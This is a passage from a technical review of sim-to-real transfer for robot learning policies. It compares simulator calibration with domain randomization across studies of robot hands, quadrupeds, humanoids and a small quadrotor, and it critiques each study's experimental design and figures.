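Jeong, Kay and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Generalized Forces with Reinforcement Learning for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, compared training with random forces and training with learned ones. A Sawyer arm had to push an object to a target, with 50 attempts per policy. Random forces gave a success rate of 70 percent. A network that had learned corrective forces from five real trajectories gave 58 percent, probably because it had overfitted them, which suggests that a correction learned from too little data can be worse than random forces.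 Training with three such networks, each fitted to different trajectories, gave 84 percent, and training with five gave 74 percent. The lead of three networks over random forces is only seven attempts and could be due to chance.

In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) compared random forces with parameter randomization on another Sawyer arm. The three tasks were reaching a point, pushing a puck to a target, and tilting a plate so that an object slid to a target. They first fitted the arm's controller gains, damping and joint friction to recorded motion. The table gives the percentage of successful real trials for memoryless policies, with 21 trials each for reaching and pushing and 7 for sliding.

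| Training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted simulator only | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| Randomized parameters | 62 | 33 | 0 |
| Random forces | 86 | 81 | 14 |
| Random forces, sensor noise and delay | 71 | 38 | 0 |

The fitted simulator was not enough for any task. Random forces did best throughout and took a few hours to tune, while parameter randomization took several days because it involved up to 67 parameters. Valassakis and colleagues cautiously conclude that random forces are at least as good when tuning time is short.

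The pushing results do not show that random forces work better than randomized parameters. Adding sensor noise and delay to the random forces cut real-world success from 81 to 38 percent. This is close to the 33 percent for randomized parameters, which also included noise and delay. Both policies often failed in simulation too, so their lower success may come largely from how hard they were to train. Memory did not help with random forces. A recurrent policy reached the target in only 10 percent of real trials, whereas the recurrent policy did best in Peng's puck experiment.

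Forces redrawn at every step also imitate persistent errors poorly. If a random torque lies between −5 and 5 newton-metres, its average over 100 steps is typically only about 0.3. Unmodelled friction of 2 newton-metres opposes a joint throughout a movement in one direction, and the policy would almost never experience such sustained resistance in training. Random forces teach the policy to recover from being knocked off course, but not to push harder against constant resistance.

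In ASAP, Gao and colleagues made a related comparison in simulation. Policies trained further with random noise added to their commands had a larger tracking error than those trained further with the learned correction, whose error was 126 millimetres. The paper gives the best result with noise as 150 millimetres in one place and 173 in another. The noise was never negative, so it pushed every command in the same direction, and noise centred on zero might have done better.

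Training in several physics engines at once exposes a policy to errors that are more consistent than random forces, because each engine calculates contact and advances the motion in its own way. *PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains one G1 policy in IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis together and tests it in MuJoCo, which was not used in training. Over 14 motions, this policy succeeded 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a policy trained only in IsaacGym, 12 percent for Genesis and 4 percent for IsaacSim. The paper's headline gain of 52.8 percentage points is over IsaacSim, the weakest of the three, while the gain over IsaacGym was only 6.4 points. Adding an engine does not always help, since training in IsaacSim and Genesis together gave 10 percent, slightly worse than Genesis alone.

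Lei and colleagues compared training in several physics engines with parameter randomization in one, using a single motion, a basketball jump shot. When tested in MuJoCo, the policies trained with randomization in one engine succeeded 10 percent of the time, and the policy trained in three engines succeeded every time. The team also ran policies successfully on a real G1 robot, but those policies had also been trained with parameter randomization, and there was no single-engine policy for comparison.

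The paper proves that a blend of engines can have a smaller reality gap than any one of them. The proof assumes that the real dynamics are closer to some blend than to any single engine, and it uses the best blend, which an engineer would not know. If two engines predict contact forces of 10 and 14 newtons and the real force is 12, an equal blend is exact. If the real force is 20, the engine that predicts 14 is more accurate than any blend. Engines that load the same robot description also share its omissions, so training in three of them cannot prepare a policy for backlash that none of them simulates.

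### Putting the missing structure into the simulator

When engineers know which mechanism is missing from a simulator, they can sometimes add it directly. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) do this in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms* for a quadruped whose knee motors sit near the hips and move the lower legs through rods. The simulator models each leg as an open chain with a motor at each joint.

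Let $q_1$ be the hip angle and $q_2$ the knee angle. The real hip motor turns by $q_1$, but the knee motor turns by $q_1+q_2$ because it follows the lower leg's angle relative to the body. Swinging the hip with the knee locked therefore turns both motors on the real robot but only the hip motor in simulation. If each motor has inertia $\bar J$ after gearing, the motors contribute these inertia matrices:

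$$M_{\text{real}}=\begin{bmatrix}2\bar J & \bar J\\ \bar J & \bar J\end{bmatrix},\qquad M_{\text{sim}}=\begin{bmatrix}\bar J & 0\\ 0 & \bar J\end{bmatrix}$$

The top row gives the hip torque needed to accelerate the real robot's motors, $2\bar J\,\ddot q_1+\bar J\,\ddot q_2$. The hip seems to have an armature of $2\bar J$ when the knee is locked, $3\bar J$ when the knee accelerates equally in the same direction, and $\bar J$ when it accelerates equally in the opposite direction. The measured $\bar J$ is 0.0162 kg m², so a fit could return anything from 0.016 to 0.049 kg m² depending on the recorded motion. Randomizing the armature would not help, because a joint's armature resists only that joint's own acceleration, while the hip torque also depends on the knee's.

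Hong and colleagues raise the hip's armature and damping to the correct values, then add the missing coupling as an extra torque at each simulation step. In a fuller version, they also measure the inertia of the whole leg and include the part that the open-chain model omits. The policy runs on the robot without any correction.

With a leg swinging freely, adding the motor coupling to the simulator cut the average position error by 81 percent. The simulator already had the measured motor inertia, damping and delay, so good values for those parameters had not been enough. Another test, in which the robot pitched back and forth with one foot on a force plate, showed that a simulator can match a robot's motion well and still have the forces wrong. The simulated body motion was close to the real motion with or without the coupling, but adding it cut the error in the foot's force from 27.1 to 9.5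 newtons.

The robot then walked in circles. The difference between simulated and real velocity averaged 17.3 percent of the command without the correction, 15.7 percent with the motor coupling and 9.9 percent with the fuller version. Most of this improvement came from measuring the leg's inertia, which also corrected errors in the design drawings, so part of the improvement is ordinary calibration. Heavy randomization of the legs' mass, inertia and centre of mass, without the correction, gave a difference of 21.5 percent. These figures measure how well simulation predicted the robot's velocity, so they do not show that heavy randomization produced a worse gait.

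For this linkage, a few measured values and a better equation made a learned correction unnecessary, and broad randomization was not an adequate substitute for them. The model still omits backlash, nonlinear friction and flexing parts. The walking policies were trained with 5 percent variation in leg mass and inertia. Hong and colleagues recommend correcting the model's structure first, then randomizing to cover the remaining uncertainty.

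## Combining calibration with randomization, and what each costs

Teams commonly measure the robot first, then randomize each simulator parameter over a range centred on its measured value. The remaining uncertainty sets the width of the range.

The one-line controller shows why the two remedies fit together. When its actuator strength $b$ could lie anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, randomized training left 7.7 percent of the error after each step on a robot with $b=1$. Suppose a measurement now gives $b=1.02$ with a standard deviation of 0.05. A controller that trusts this estimate leaves 2.0 percent. Training over the whole distribution gives

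$$k=\frac{1.02}{1.02^2+0.05^2}=0.978$$

and leaves 2.2 percent. After a good measurement, randomizing over what remains uncertain costs almost nothing in this example. It is worth more when a small error in the estimate could make the robot unstable.

*AdaDexTrack* (Adalibieke, Han and colleagues, 2026) combines calibration with randomization to train a policy that handles objects with a 16-joint hand on a six-joint arm, following motions generated from written instructions. The team drove each real joint with sine waves of several frequencies and amplitudes, replayed the commands in simulation, and used CMA-ES to fit the joint's stiffness and damping. During training, they scaled the robot's link masses, joint friction, stiffness and damping by 0.9 to 1.1, and the objects' mass and friction by 0.7 to 1.3. The robot's range can be narrower because the team can measure the robot and it stays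 the same from one task to the next, while the objects change.

However, only the stiffness and damping ranges are centred on fitted values. If the simulator's nominal joint friction is zero, the URDF default, scaling it has no effect, and the fitted damping may compensate for some of the missing friction.

On the real robot, the policy stayed within the error limits 52 percent of the time on new motions and 37 percent on new objects. The team also put high-friction tape on the fingertips and objects, which made grasping easier. They did not test a policy without the calibration or without the randomization, so the results do not show how much either contributed. *WM-Craftnet* (2026) uses the same approach for a 22-joint hand. Its calibration adjusts the gains until the simulated response to a 1-hertz sine wave matches the real one, and randomizing friction and gains covers the remaining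 mismatch.

### Computing the ranges from real data

A width of plus or minus 10 percent is usually an engineer's judgement. Several methods compute the ranges from robot data instead.

SimOpt alternates between training and short tests on the robot. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, start with a bell-shaped distribution over the simulator's parameters and train a policy on it. They run the policy a few times on the real robot and many times in simulation, each time with different parameters. The method then shifts the distribution towards the parameters that best reproduced the real runs, and training resumes. Each update minimizes

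$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[D(\tau_\xi,\tau_{\text{real}})\big]$$

where $\phi$ holds the distribution's mean and covariance, and $D$ measures the difference between a simulated run $\tau_\xi$ and a real one. A limit on the size of each update keeps the distribution near the one on which the current policy trained.

The method needs access to the robot throughout training, but it does not require measuring every state variable or the reward in reality. In one task, an arm had to swing a peg on a rope into a hole, and the team recorded only the joint angles and the peg's position, not the rope's stiffness. Starting with very wide randomization ranges made this task impossible in many simulations, because the peg was too large for the hole or the rope was too short to reach it.

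SimOpt is a less reliable way to set widths. Its objective is an average, so for a fixed policy it is lowest when all the probability is on the single best parameter set. The width that remains depends partly on the update limit and on when the engineer stops the optimization.

*BayesSim* (Ramos, Possas and Fox, 2019) infers from data how widely to randomize. It uses simulated runs with many different parameters to learn which parameters are plausible given a recorded motion, then applies this to trajectories from the physical robot. The result is a posterior, a probability distribution over the parameters given the data. If high inertia with a strong motor explains the data as well as low inertia with a weak one, the posterior can include both pairs and exclude mismatched combinations, which independent ranges would include. Ramos and colleagues report that randomizing over the posterior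 outperformed randomizing over uniform ranges. But a posterior covers only the parameters in the simulator. If the simulator's friction equation is wrong, more data can narrow the distribution around a wrong value.

BayRn, short for Bayesian domain randomization, chooses its randomization ranges by the reward a policy earns on the real robot instead of by matching motions. It trains a policy with one choice of ranges, measures that policy's reward on the robot, and uses a statistical model of all the rewards so far to choose the next ranges. Vuong and colleagues also argue for targeting real performance directly, on the grounds that matching trajectories is only a proxy for it. Every choice of ranges requires training a new policy and testing it on the real robot, and the method needs some way to measure reward on the hardware.

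DROPO uses recordings made beforehand, which can come from an older policy or from a person guiding the robot. It resets the simulator to a recorded state, applies the recorded command under many parameter draws, and compares the predicted next states with the real one. CMA-ES then searches for the parameter means and variances that make the recorded data most likely. This gives a reason to choose a particular width, because a range that is too narrow makes the real outcome look nearly impossible, while one that is too wide spreads probability over outcomes that did not occur. DROPO needs the robot's full state to reset the simulator, and measuring that state on a walking robot usually requires motion capture.

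*Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark* (Tiboni, Arndt and colleagues, 2023) compared SimOpt, BayRn, DROPO and DROID, another method that replays recordings. The comparison used four simulated robots with 4 to 30 unknown parameters each. A second simulation stood in for reality and supplied at most five recordings of 200 steps, about 10 seconds of motion in all. Some tests added sensor noise, and others held some parameters at values 20 percent too low and left them out of the search.

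- **SimOpt** solved all four tasks within five recordings when only the fitted parameters were wrong. With noise or the wrongly fixed parameters, it struggled on the humanoid, because a poor intermediate policy produced poor data for the next update.
- **BayRn** worked on the simplest robot, a one-legged hopper, and did best there when some parameters were wrongly fixed. It did badly with eight or more parameters, and the team did not run it on the humanoid.
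- **DROID** replayed a whole recording without correction, so a simulated robot could fall early and make the rest of the comparison useless. Its ranges also shrank almost to nothing, which turned it into ordinary calibration.
- **DROPO** had the highest average return and often needed only one recording, but it took longer to run and needed more tuning.

The DROPO result warrants some caution because the simulated target gave the method the full state it needs, and because three of the benchmark's authors had developed DROPO. None of the tests used a real robot, where the mechanisms missing from the simulator would be more complicated than a parameter set 20 percent too low.

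### The calibration beneath OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI's robot-hand projects of 2018 and 2019 combined heavy randomization with considerable calibration work. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), a tendon-driven hand with 24 joints turned a block to one target orientation after another. The team recorded a few minutes of finger motion and fitted 264 parameter values to it, including joint damping, static friction, actuator gains and backlash. Training then randomized the parameters over wide ranges centred on these values, scaling joint damping by 0.3 to 3 and actuator gains by 0.75 to 1.5.

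The real hand completed an average of 18.8 rotations before dropping the block or running out of time when its policy was trained with all the randomization, and 1.1 when it was trained with none. The average was 3.5 when training left out only the randomization of physical parameters, and also 3.5 when it left out only the models of effects such as backlash, delay and lost tracking markers. Every policy trained in a simulator built from the calibrated model, so calibration alone was not enough for this task. The experiment did not include randomization around uncalibrated values, although the team had found that the centres of the ranges needed to be realistic.

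By 2019, the team had noticed that the simulated fingers bent wrongly. The two end joints of each finger travelled roughly the same distance, whereas on the real hand one bent before the other. The team added a tendon and pulleys to each simulated finger and refitted the parameters. According to *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), this raised the average number of face turns on a simplified cube from 4.8 to 14.3, over ten trials with each model. The result shows that a more accurate hand model still helped, but it does not isolate the value of fitting, because the old simulator had also been calibrated and the new one changed both structure and parameters.

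The team calibrated the simulated Rubik's cube much less carefully. They roughly matched its behaviour to that of a real cube and relied on randomization for the rest, much as Adalibieke and colleagues did with their objects in 2026.

The 2019 project also introduced automatic domain randomization, which widens the ranges as the policy improves. Each range starts as a single point at the calibrated value. In about half of the episodes, the algorithm fixes one parameter at an edge of its range and draws the others at random from theirs. Once it has 240 results for that edge, it averages the goals reached per episode. If the average is at least 20, it moves the edge outwards by a small step, and if the average is 10 or less, it moves the edge back.

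The table shows how policies trained in different ways performed on the real hand in the block task, with standard errors over ten trials.

| Policy | Rotations | Seconds per rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, tested in 2018 | 18.8 ± 5.4 | not given |
| Same policy, tested again in 2019 | 4.0 ± 1.7 | 17.2 |
| 2018 ranges, retrained in the 2019 simulator | 2.7 ± 1.1 | 31.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 13.3 ± 3.6 | 4.5 |
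| Automatic ranges, much longer training | 32.0 ± 6.4 | 5.2 |

The third and fourth rows are the fairest comparison, because the two policies used the same network and computing resources and both trained for about 14 days. The policy trained with automatic ranges achieved almost five times as many rotations as the other. On the full cube, the best policy completed, in two of ten trials, a sequence equivalent to solving a hard scramble. With the 2018 ranges, the hand averaged 1.8 successful moves of the 43 required.

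Automatic randomization needs no real data after the initial calibration, but it therefore widens the ranges as long as the policy performs well in simulation, whether or not the extra variation resembles the real robot. In *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba (2020) tested policies saved at different points in training. In one run, widening the ranges at first raised the real hand's average from 1.6 to 3.4 rotations. Further widening raised it only to 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These policies were much weaker than the best ones from 2019, so the plateau may have come from the training method as well as the ranges.

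To decide when to stop, Zhang and colleagues trained a second network in the same randomized simulations to predict the hand's next state, and scored its predictions on about 500 recordings from real hands. The score stopped improving at about the same point as real performance. A fixed set of recordings can therefore replace some of the robot trials needed to choose a policy.

In the same paper, policies averaged 2.5 rotations when trained in a simulator with parameters fixed at calibrated values, 5.6 when the parameters were randomized within fixed ranges, and 25.0 when the ranges were set automatically. These averages come from a pool of recorded runs, and even the first simulator varied effects such as backlash and delay. The averages are consistent with the 2018 result that this hand needed randomization as well as calibration.

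### What each approach costs

Measuring a robot takes little robot time. PACE needs about 20 seconds of motion, and the 2018 hand needed a few minutes. Randomization needs no measurements, but it can take more robot time overall, because engineers who set ranges by hand have to test a policy, adjust the ranges and train again. OpenAI's 2018 result took several months of such tuning. *Physical AI* points out that each real attempt also uses equipment and often needs a person to supervise and reset the robot. SimOpt and BayRn automate the adjustment but still run unfinished policies on the hardware, and some of these policies may be unsafe.

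The instruments a team needs depend more on the specific method than on whether it uses calibration or randomization. PACE needs only joint angle sensors. OpenAI used a motion-capture system with 16 cameras to improve the calibration of the hand's joint sensors and to track the fingertips while the policy ran. A team that relies on randomization may therefore still need expensive sensors if its policy depends on them.

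The clearest drawback of randomization used to be the computing it required. In the 2018 project, learning to turn the block took about 3 years of simulated experience without randomization and 100 years with it. On 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics cards, randomization increased training time from 1.5 hours to 50, adding roughly 300,000 core-hours. The Rubik's cube policy trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months, using 29,440 cores and 64 graphics cards. By comparison, PACE's fit takes 10 to 24 hours on one consumer graphics card.

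Faster simulators have since changed this balance for walking. The 15-minute humanoid training described at the start included randomization and ran on a single GPU, so for that task a PACE fit can take longer than training the policy. Harder manipulation tasks still need more compute. Adalibieke and colleagues trained each of their specialist policies for about 3 hours on one GPU, then spent two days on eight GPUs combining them into one policy. These times are for the whole task, and the team did not measure how much of them was due to randomization.

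Engineering time is harder to compare because few papers record it. Calibration requires someone to choose a safe motion, write the replay, and check the fit against new data. Randomization requires someone to decide what to vary and by how much, and sometimes to model the effects first. The 2018 team had to write simulations of backlash, delay and sensor dropouts before they could randomize them. A team with one robot can reuse a careful measurement for many policies. With a hundred robots, measuring each one may take more engineering time than training a single policy to tolerate their differences.

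Wide ranges can also reduce performance by making a policy conservative, though the block task gives only weak evidence of this. The policy with the widest ranges took 5.2 seconds per rotation, compared with 4.5 for the one with narrower automatic ranges. But it completed more than twice as many rotations before failing, which mattered more than speed because the task ends when the hand drops the block.

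A policy with memory also needs time to infer the robot's physical properties. In simulation, the first turn of the Rubik's cube in each trial took about 1.6 seconds longer than later turns, which settled at about 4 seconds each. The policy was also more likely to fail early in a trial. A calibrated policy could avoid some of this delay, but it would still have to infer the properties of an unfamiliar object.

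### Why a calibration expires

A calibration describes one robot in one condition, and that condition can change with temperature, humidity and wear, as Tiboni and colleagues note. The 2018 hand also broke often, and *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* reports that repairs frequently altered the system. When comparing types of randomization, the team alternated between policies during testing so that a change in the hand would affect them all.

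The fall from 18.8 to 4.0 rotations shows how large the effect can be. The policy's weights were the same in both tests, but the hardware had changed between them. Hand-set ranges can also become outdated. When OpenAI trained a new policy with the 2018 ranges in the improved 2019 simulator, the policy achieved only 2.7 rotations. The team attributes this to not having retuned the simulation and ranges for the changed hardware.

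A calibration also may not carry over to another unit. Yang and colleagues found that fitted friction can differ even between the two arms of one robot. Zhang and colleagues tested a single Rubik's cube policy in eight set-ups, which covered three hands, two sensor arrangements and varying amounts of wear. The average number of successful rotations ranged from 4.3 to 20.3. This policy had trained with automatic randomization, so even very wide ranges did not make the hands interchangeable. The prediction score ranked the eight set-ups correctly by performance, so a worsening score on fresh recordings could warn engineers that a robot has drifted before they test a new policy on it.

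Fitted values also depend on the motor's firmware mode and on the physics engine, so an update to either can invalidate a fit.

Engineers can respond by repeating the measurement or widening the randomization ranges to cover expected changes. A 20-second recording is quick to repeat, but a new fit helps only if the team also retrains or adapts the policy. Widening makes more sense for properties that change during use, such as friction in a gearbox as it warms up. The ranges then have to cover future changes in the robot as well as error in the current measurement.

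### Simulator lock-in and heavy humanoids

*Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026) argues that calibration also ties teams to the simulator they have calibrated, a problem it calls simulator lock-in. Parameters fitted in one simulator may not work in another, and teams build their testing tools around the first. Moving to a simulator with better learning software then means repeating much of the work.

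They also argue that an accurate model can make learning harder, especially for large humanoids. Early in training, a policy explores by sending random target angles to the joints. These make a light robot stutter, and the stutter soon turns into small steps, from which the policy learns to stand and walk. A heavy robot needs stiffer joints to hold itself up, so the same random targets require much more torque.

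The paper derives the effect from a standard rule for choosing the stiffness gain, $k_p=I\omega^2$, where $I$ is the inertia at the joint and $\omega$ the joint's natural frequency. For a robot of mass $m$ and limb length $L$, $I$ grows as $mL^2$ and $\omega^2$ as $1/L$, so

$$k_p\propto mL^2\cdot\frac{1}{L}=mL$$

Making every dimension $c$ times larger multiplies the mass by $c^3$ and the length by $c$, so $k_p$ grows as $c^4$. The motor's maximum torque grows only with its volume, as $c^3$. For a given random target, the commanded torque as a share of the maximum therefore grows in proportion to $c$. If a target 0.3 radians away uses half the available torque on a small robot, it uses all of it on a robot twice as tall. Many random targets then hit the torque limit, and the policy learns little from them. Lower gains make exploration easier but transfer badly.

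The derivation assumes that the gear ratio stays fixed and the robot keeps its proportions, but real designs may change either. Engineers could also make the random targets smaller, an option the paper does not test.

Morgenstein and colleagues instead divided the work on Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik, between two simulators. They first trained a walking policy in IsaacLab on a deliberately simple model with low gains. It had no joint friction, delay, or limits on torque and speed, and it replaced Apollo's closed linkages with ordinary joints. Alongside the policy, they trained a network to predict the robot's next joint angles, body pose and foot contacts.

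The team then trained a second policy in MuJoCo, on a detailed model with the real linkages and the same high gains as the hardware. Its reward encouraged it to reproduce the movements predicted by the first network, so it could copy the gait without copying the original commands, which would not have worked with different gains. The second policy ran on Apollo with no further training.

With this method, the early stage of learning does not need the calibrated model, so a team can try a new simulator there without identifying the robot again. But the final policy still trains in a MuJoCo model already matched to the hardware through extensive system identification. The method therefore moves calibration to a later stage rather than removing it. UWLab does the same more simply by shifting gradually towards the fitted dynamics.

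The paper also states that teams have stopped using heavy randomization in favour of better identification. That may be true of some humanoid teams, but the two robot-hand systems from autumn 2026 still use both. The Apollo case includes no hardware measurements and no comparison with a policy trained in MuJoCo from the start, so it shows that the two-stage method can work but not how much it helps.

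## Experiments that compare the two approaches on one robot

Most of the systems described so far use calibration, randomization or both, but few of their developers removed one to see how well the other worked alone. The studies that tested this reach conflicting conclusions, mainly because they left out different parts of the comparison.

### What a fair comparison needs

A complete test on one robot requires four policies. The letters in the table stand for their scores on the real machine.

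| | No dynamics randomization | Dynamics randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated simulator | $U$ | $U_r$ |
| Calibrated simulator | $C$ | $C_r$ |

If calibration helps, so that $C$ is better than $U$, the share of its benefit that randomization recovers is

$$\rho=\frac{U_r-U}{C-U}$$

A value of 1 means that randomization fully replaced calibration, and 0 means that randomization did not help. The difference between $C_r$ and $C$ measures what randomization adds once the simulator is calibrated.

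The task, reward, sensor inputs, PD gains and training budget should be the same in all four conditions. Even an equal budget can favour the unrandomized policies, because policies take longer to learn in varied simulators, so experimenters should check that every policy has stopped improving. The uncalibrated simulator should be one an engineer would actually start from, such as the manufacturer's model. Each condition also needs several separately trained policies, because repeated trials of one network are weak evidence of how another network trained the same way would perform.

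### Random pushes and a wrong motor model

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) came close to this design in an early study, *Sim-to-Real*. They taught the Minitaur, a small quadruped with eight motors that drive its legs without gears, to trot and gallop. The team took the robot apart, measured and weighed the pieces, and measured motor friction. They also made two larger changes to the simulator.

The first was a new motor model. The physics engine's own position control chose whatever torque would bring each joint to the required state by the end of the time step. Simulated motors therefore stayed stable at high gains that made real motors oscillate. The team replaced this with the equation for the current in an electric motor,

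$$I=\frac{V-K_t\,\dot q}{R}$$

where $V$ is the voltage requested by the PD controller, $K_t$ the motor constant, $\dot q$ the motor's speed and $R$ its resistance. In an ideal motor, torque is proportional to current. With that assumption the real robot sank down or could not lift its feet, because real torque levels off at high current, so the team used a curve that levels off too.

The second change was to add delay, which the engine left out. The team measured the delay by sending a brief voltage spike and timing the movement. It was 3 milliseconds for the PD loop and usually 15 to 19 milliseconds for the policy, which ran on a separate computer.

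Tan and colleagues trained 100 policies to trot under each condition, chose the three with the highest simulated scores and ran each three times on the robot. Policies trained in the default simulator scored well in simulation and poorly in reality, whether or not training had included random pushes of 130 to 220 newtons. Policies trained in the improved simulator with the same kind of pushes had real scores close to their simulated ones. Leaving either the motor model or the delay out of the simulator made the policies fail on the robot.

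A second test kept the improved simulator and compared training with and without randomization. The improved simulator had already made transfer possible. Randomization narrowed the remaining gap and made transfer more reliable. With the best combination, which used randomization and only four sensor inputs, the robot trotted more than 3 metres and stayed up for the full 6 seconds in all nine runs.

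The value of $U_r$ is still uncertain. He and Xu cite the study as evidence that dynamics randomization alone was insufficient, but the default simulator was tested only with pushes, not with varied parameters. The study's team found that pushes and varied parameters had similar effects and grouped them together. They differ for delay, however, because a push lasting 0.06 seconds every 1.2 seconds does not resemble a lag that is always present, while the delay range that the team used elsewhere, 0 to 40 milliseconds, contains the true value. Randomizing delay might have made some of the failed policies work, but it would have required adding delay to the simulator, which was half of the improvement being tested.

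The study also found that randomized policies scored more consistently but lower on average across many simulated test conditions. Each test changed one parameter and left the rest at their defaults, whereas training varied them all together, so the tests favoured policies trained for the default robot.

### Randomization around a model that is already good

Two studies from 2020 started with better models and found little use for randomization. In *Sim2Real Transfer for Reinforcement Learning without Dynamics Randomization*, Kaspar, Munoz Osorio and Bock (2020) trained a seven-joint KUKA arm to insert a peg into a hole. Their first policies worked "pretty poorly" on the real arm, though the paper gives no figures. They then ran scripted commands on the arm and used CMA-ES to adjust the simulator's gravity, link masses and joint damping until the simulated hand followed the recorded path.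 The true value of gravity was already known, so the fitted value probably compensates for other errors, such as those in the arm's own gravity compensation.

After identification, the team tested each policy 20 times at each of three hole positions. They used the peg shape from training and then a triangular peg that the policies had not been trained on.

| Policy | Peg shape from training | Triangular peg |
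|---|---|---|
| Not randomized | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Not randomized, also given four past readings and commands | 60 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Randomized | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

Every policy succeeded in every trial with the familiar peg, so that test was too easy to show any difference between them. The randomized policy's ten failures with the triangular peg all came at one hole position, where it succeeded 10 times out of 20. That is too many failures to attribute to chance, but they may be peculiar to one trained network, because randomized training was unstable and sometimes failed to learn the task at all. Randomized training varied gravity, link masses, joint damping and surface friction, none of which prepares a policy for a new peg shape.

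Kaspar and colleagues showed that this task did not need randomization once the simulated arm was calibrated. They did not train a randomized policy in the uncalibrated simulator, so it remains open whether randomization could have made the calibration unnecessary.

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained the Laikago, a Unitree quadruped, to walk, trot and pace without dynamics randomization. The policies worked on the real robot without further adaptation on the hardware, which an earlier project with the same robot model had needed.

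To see why, the team measured how much error each policy could tolerate without the robot falling within 10 seconds. In simulation, the trotting policies tolerated about 9 kg of extra mass, a delay of 17 milliseconds, and a drop in stiffness from 40 to 27 newton-metres per radian. The one trotting policy tested on the real robot had nearly the same limits: 10 kg, 16 milliseconds, and a stiffness of 27 newton-metres per radian. The actual errors were far smaller. The manufacturer's figure for body mass is typically within 5 percent, and the robot's delay was usually below 4 milliseconds.

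The Laikago therefore belongs in the calibrated row of the table, even though the team did no system identification of their own. Ordinary feedback was enough to compensate for the remaining errors. After deliberate calibration, PACE's policies also walked without dynamics randomization. Simulation and reality agreed less closely for pacing, where the simulated robot carried 20 kg and the real one carried 8 kg.

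Randomizing this good model lowered the trotting policy's top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second, both in simulation and on the robot.

### How gains and sensor inputs change the result

Neither study tested the simulator alone, because the low-level controller also affects how much a modelling error matters. The policy in the peg task did not choose joint angles. Every 50 milliseconds or so, it chose a push on the arm's hand in three directions and a rotation about the vertical axis. A faster controller, running at least every 5 milliseconds, converted the push $f$ into joint torques. Leaving out a term that damps spare joint motion, the conversion is

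$$\tau=J^{\top}\Lambda f$$

where the matrix $J$ relates joint speeds to hand speeds and $\Lambda$ is the arm's inertia as it appears at the hand. Multiplying by $\Lambda$ makes the hand respond to a given command in roughly the same way in any posture. The controller also held the other two rotations fixed, so the policy had four numbers to choose instead of seven torques.

This controller is compliant, so the hand gives way when it touches something. Suppose a position controller with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre has a target 2 millimetres below the real surface because the simulator has the height slightly wrong. It presses down with 20 newtons, and would press harder if the error were larger. With a force command, the same height error does not increase the force, and the peg can slide along the surface until it drops into the hole. The policy could find the hole even after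 the team covered the camera and moved the hole by up to 2 centimetres. A robot cannot search like this during a throw or a jump. The controller also needs a good model of the arm's inertia to compute $\Lambda$, so it still requires some calibration.

The Laikago's soft joints worked in a similar way. At a stiffness of 40, a joint 0.1 radians from its target receives 4 newton-metres of torque. The joints lagged well behind their targets, and the policy in effect used the targets to control force. At a stiffness of 160, the same error produces 16 newton-metres, and the joints followed their targets closely. When a foot landed later than it had in simulation, the controller still drove the leg through the planned motion, and the robot sometimes kicked backward with a foot that should have been on the ground. Trotting policies trained at the higher stiffness failed on the robot with or without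 randomization.

Pacing policies also failed when Xie and colleagues removed the body's velocity from their inputs. The robot drifted and fell sideways, and neither dynamics randomization nor sideways pushes during training prevented this. These policies had no memory, and it is hard to tell from one reading of joint angles and tilt how fast the body is drifting. Randomization raised the delay the simulated robot could tolerate from 12 to 38 milliseconds, but the real robot did not need this. Randomization also reduced the sideways push the robot could withstand from 22 to 13 newtons.

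Giving a policy more inputs can make it perform worse on the real robot. On the Minitaur, removing the motor angles lowered the policies' scores in simulation and raised them on the robot. Tan and colleagues suggest that a policy with many inputs receives combinations of readings on the real robot that did not occur in training. On the Laikago, however, body velocity was worth including because the policy could not balance without it.

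Xie and colleagues conclude that randomization is "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings. The Laikago's model was already accurate enough for a policy with soft joints and velocity feedback to work without it. Randomization was not enough for policies with stiff joints or no velocity feedback, because varying mass, inertia, gain and delay does not soften the joints or supply the missing feedback. The team did not test whether a more accurate simulator would have made those policies work. Their conclusion therefore leaves open whether randomization can replace calibration on a robot whose model is poor.

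### Parameters made wrong on purpose

One way to test whether robustness training can replace calibration is to start with a good model and introduce a known error. Xie and colleagues did this by adding artificial delay to the Laikago. Without randomization, the policy failed beyond 17 milliseconds. A policy trained with random delays of up to 20 milliseconds, and nothing else randomized, coped with 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on the robot. At 25 milliseconds, the randomized policy walked and the other fell, and the engineer did not need to know the exact delay. The comparison lacks a policy trained at exactly 25 milliseconds, which would show how well calibration handles the same delay.

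Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy*, tested all four combinations of calibration and randomization on a real Crazyflie, a very small quadrotor. They calibrated its mass, inertia, motor response time and thrust coefficient, which relates rotor speed to thrust. They then set one parameter at a time 30 percent too high and trained policies with and without randomizing it by 30 percent. The table gives the average horizontal distance from a figure-eight path, in centimetres, at speeds of up to 1.6 metres per second. With everything calibrated and nothing randomized, the error was 2.8 centimetres.

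| Parameter | 30% too high | 30% too high, randomized | Calibrated, randomized by 30% | Calibrated, randomized by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | failed | failed | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| Inertia | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Motor response time | 3.6 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Thrust coefficient | 10.7 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

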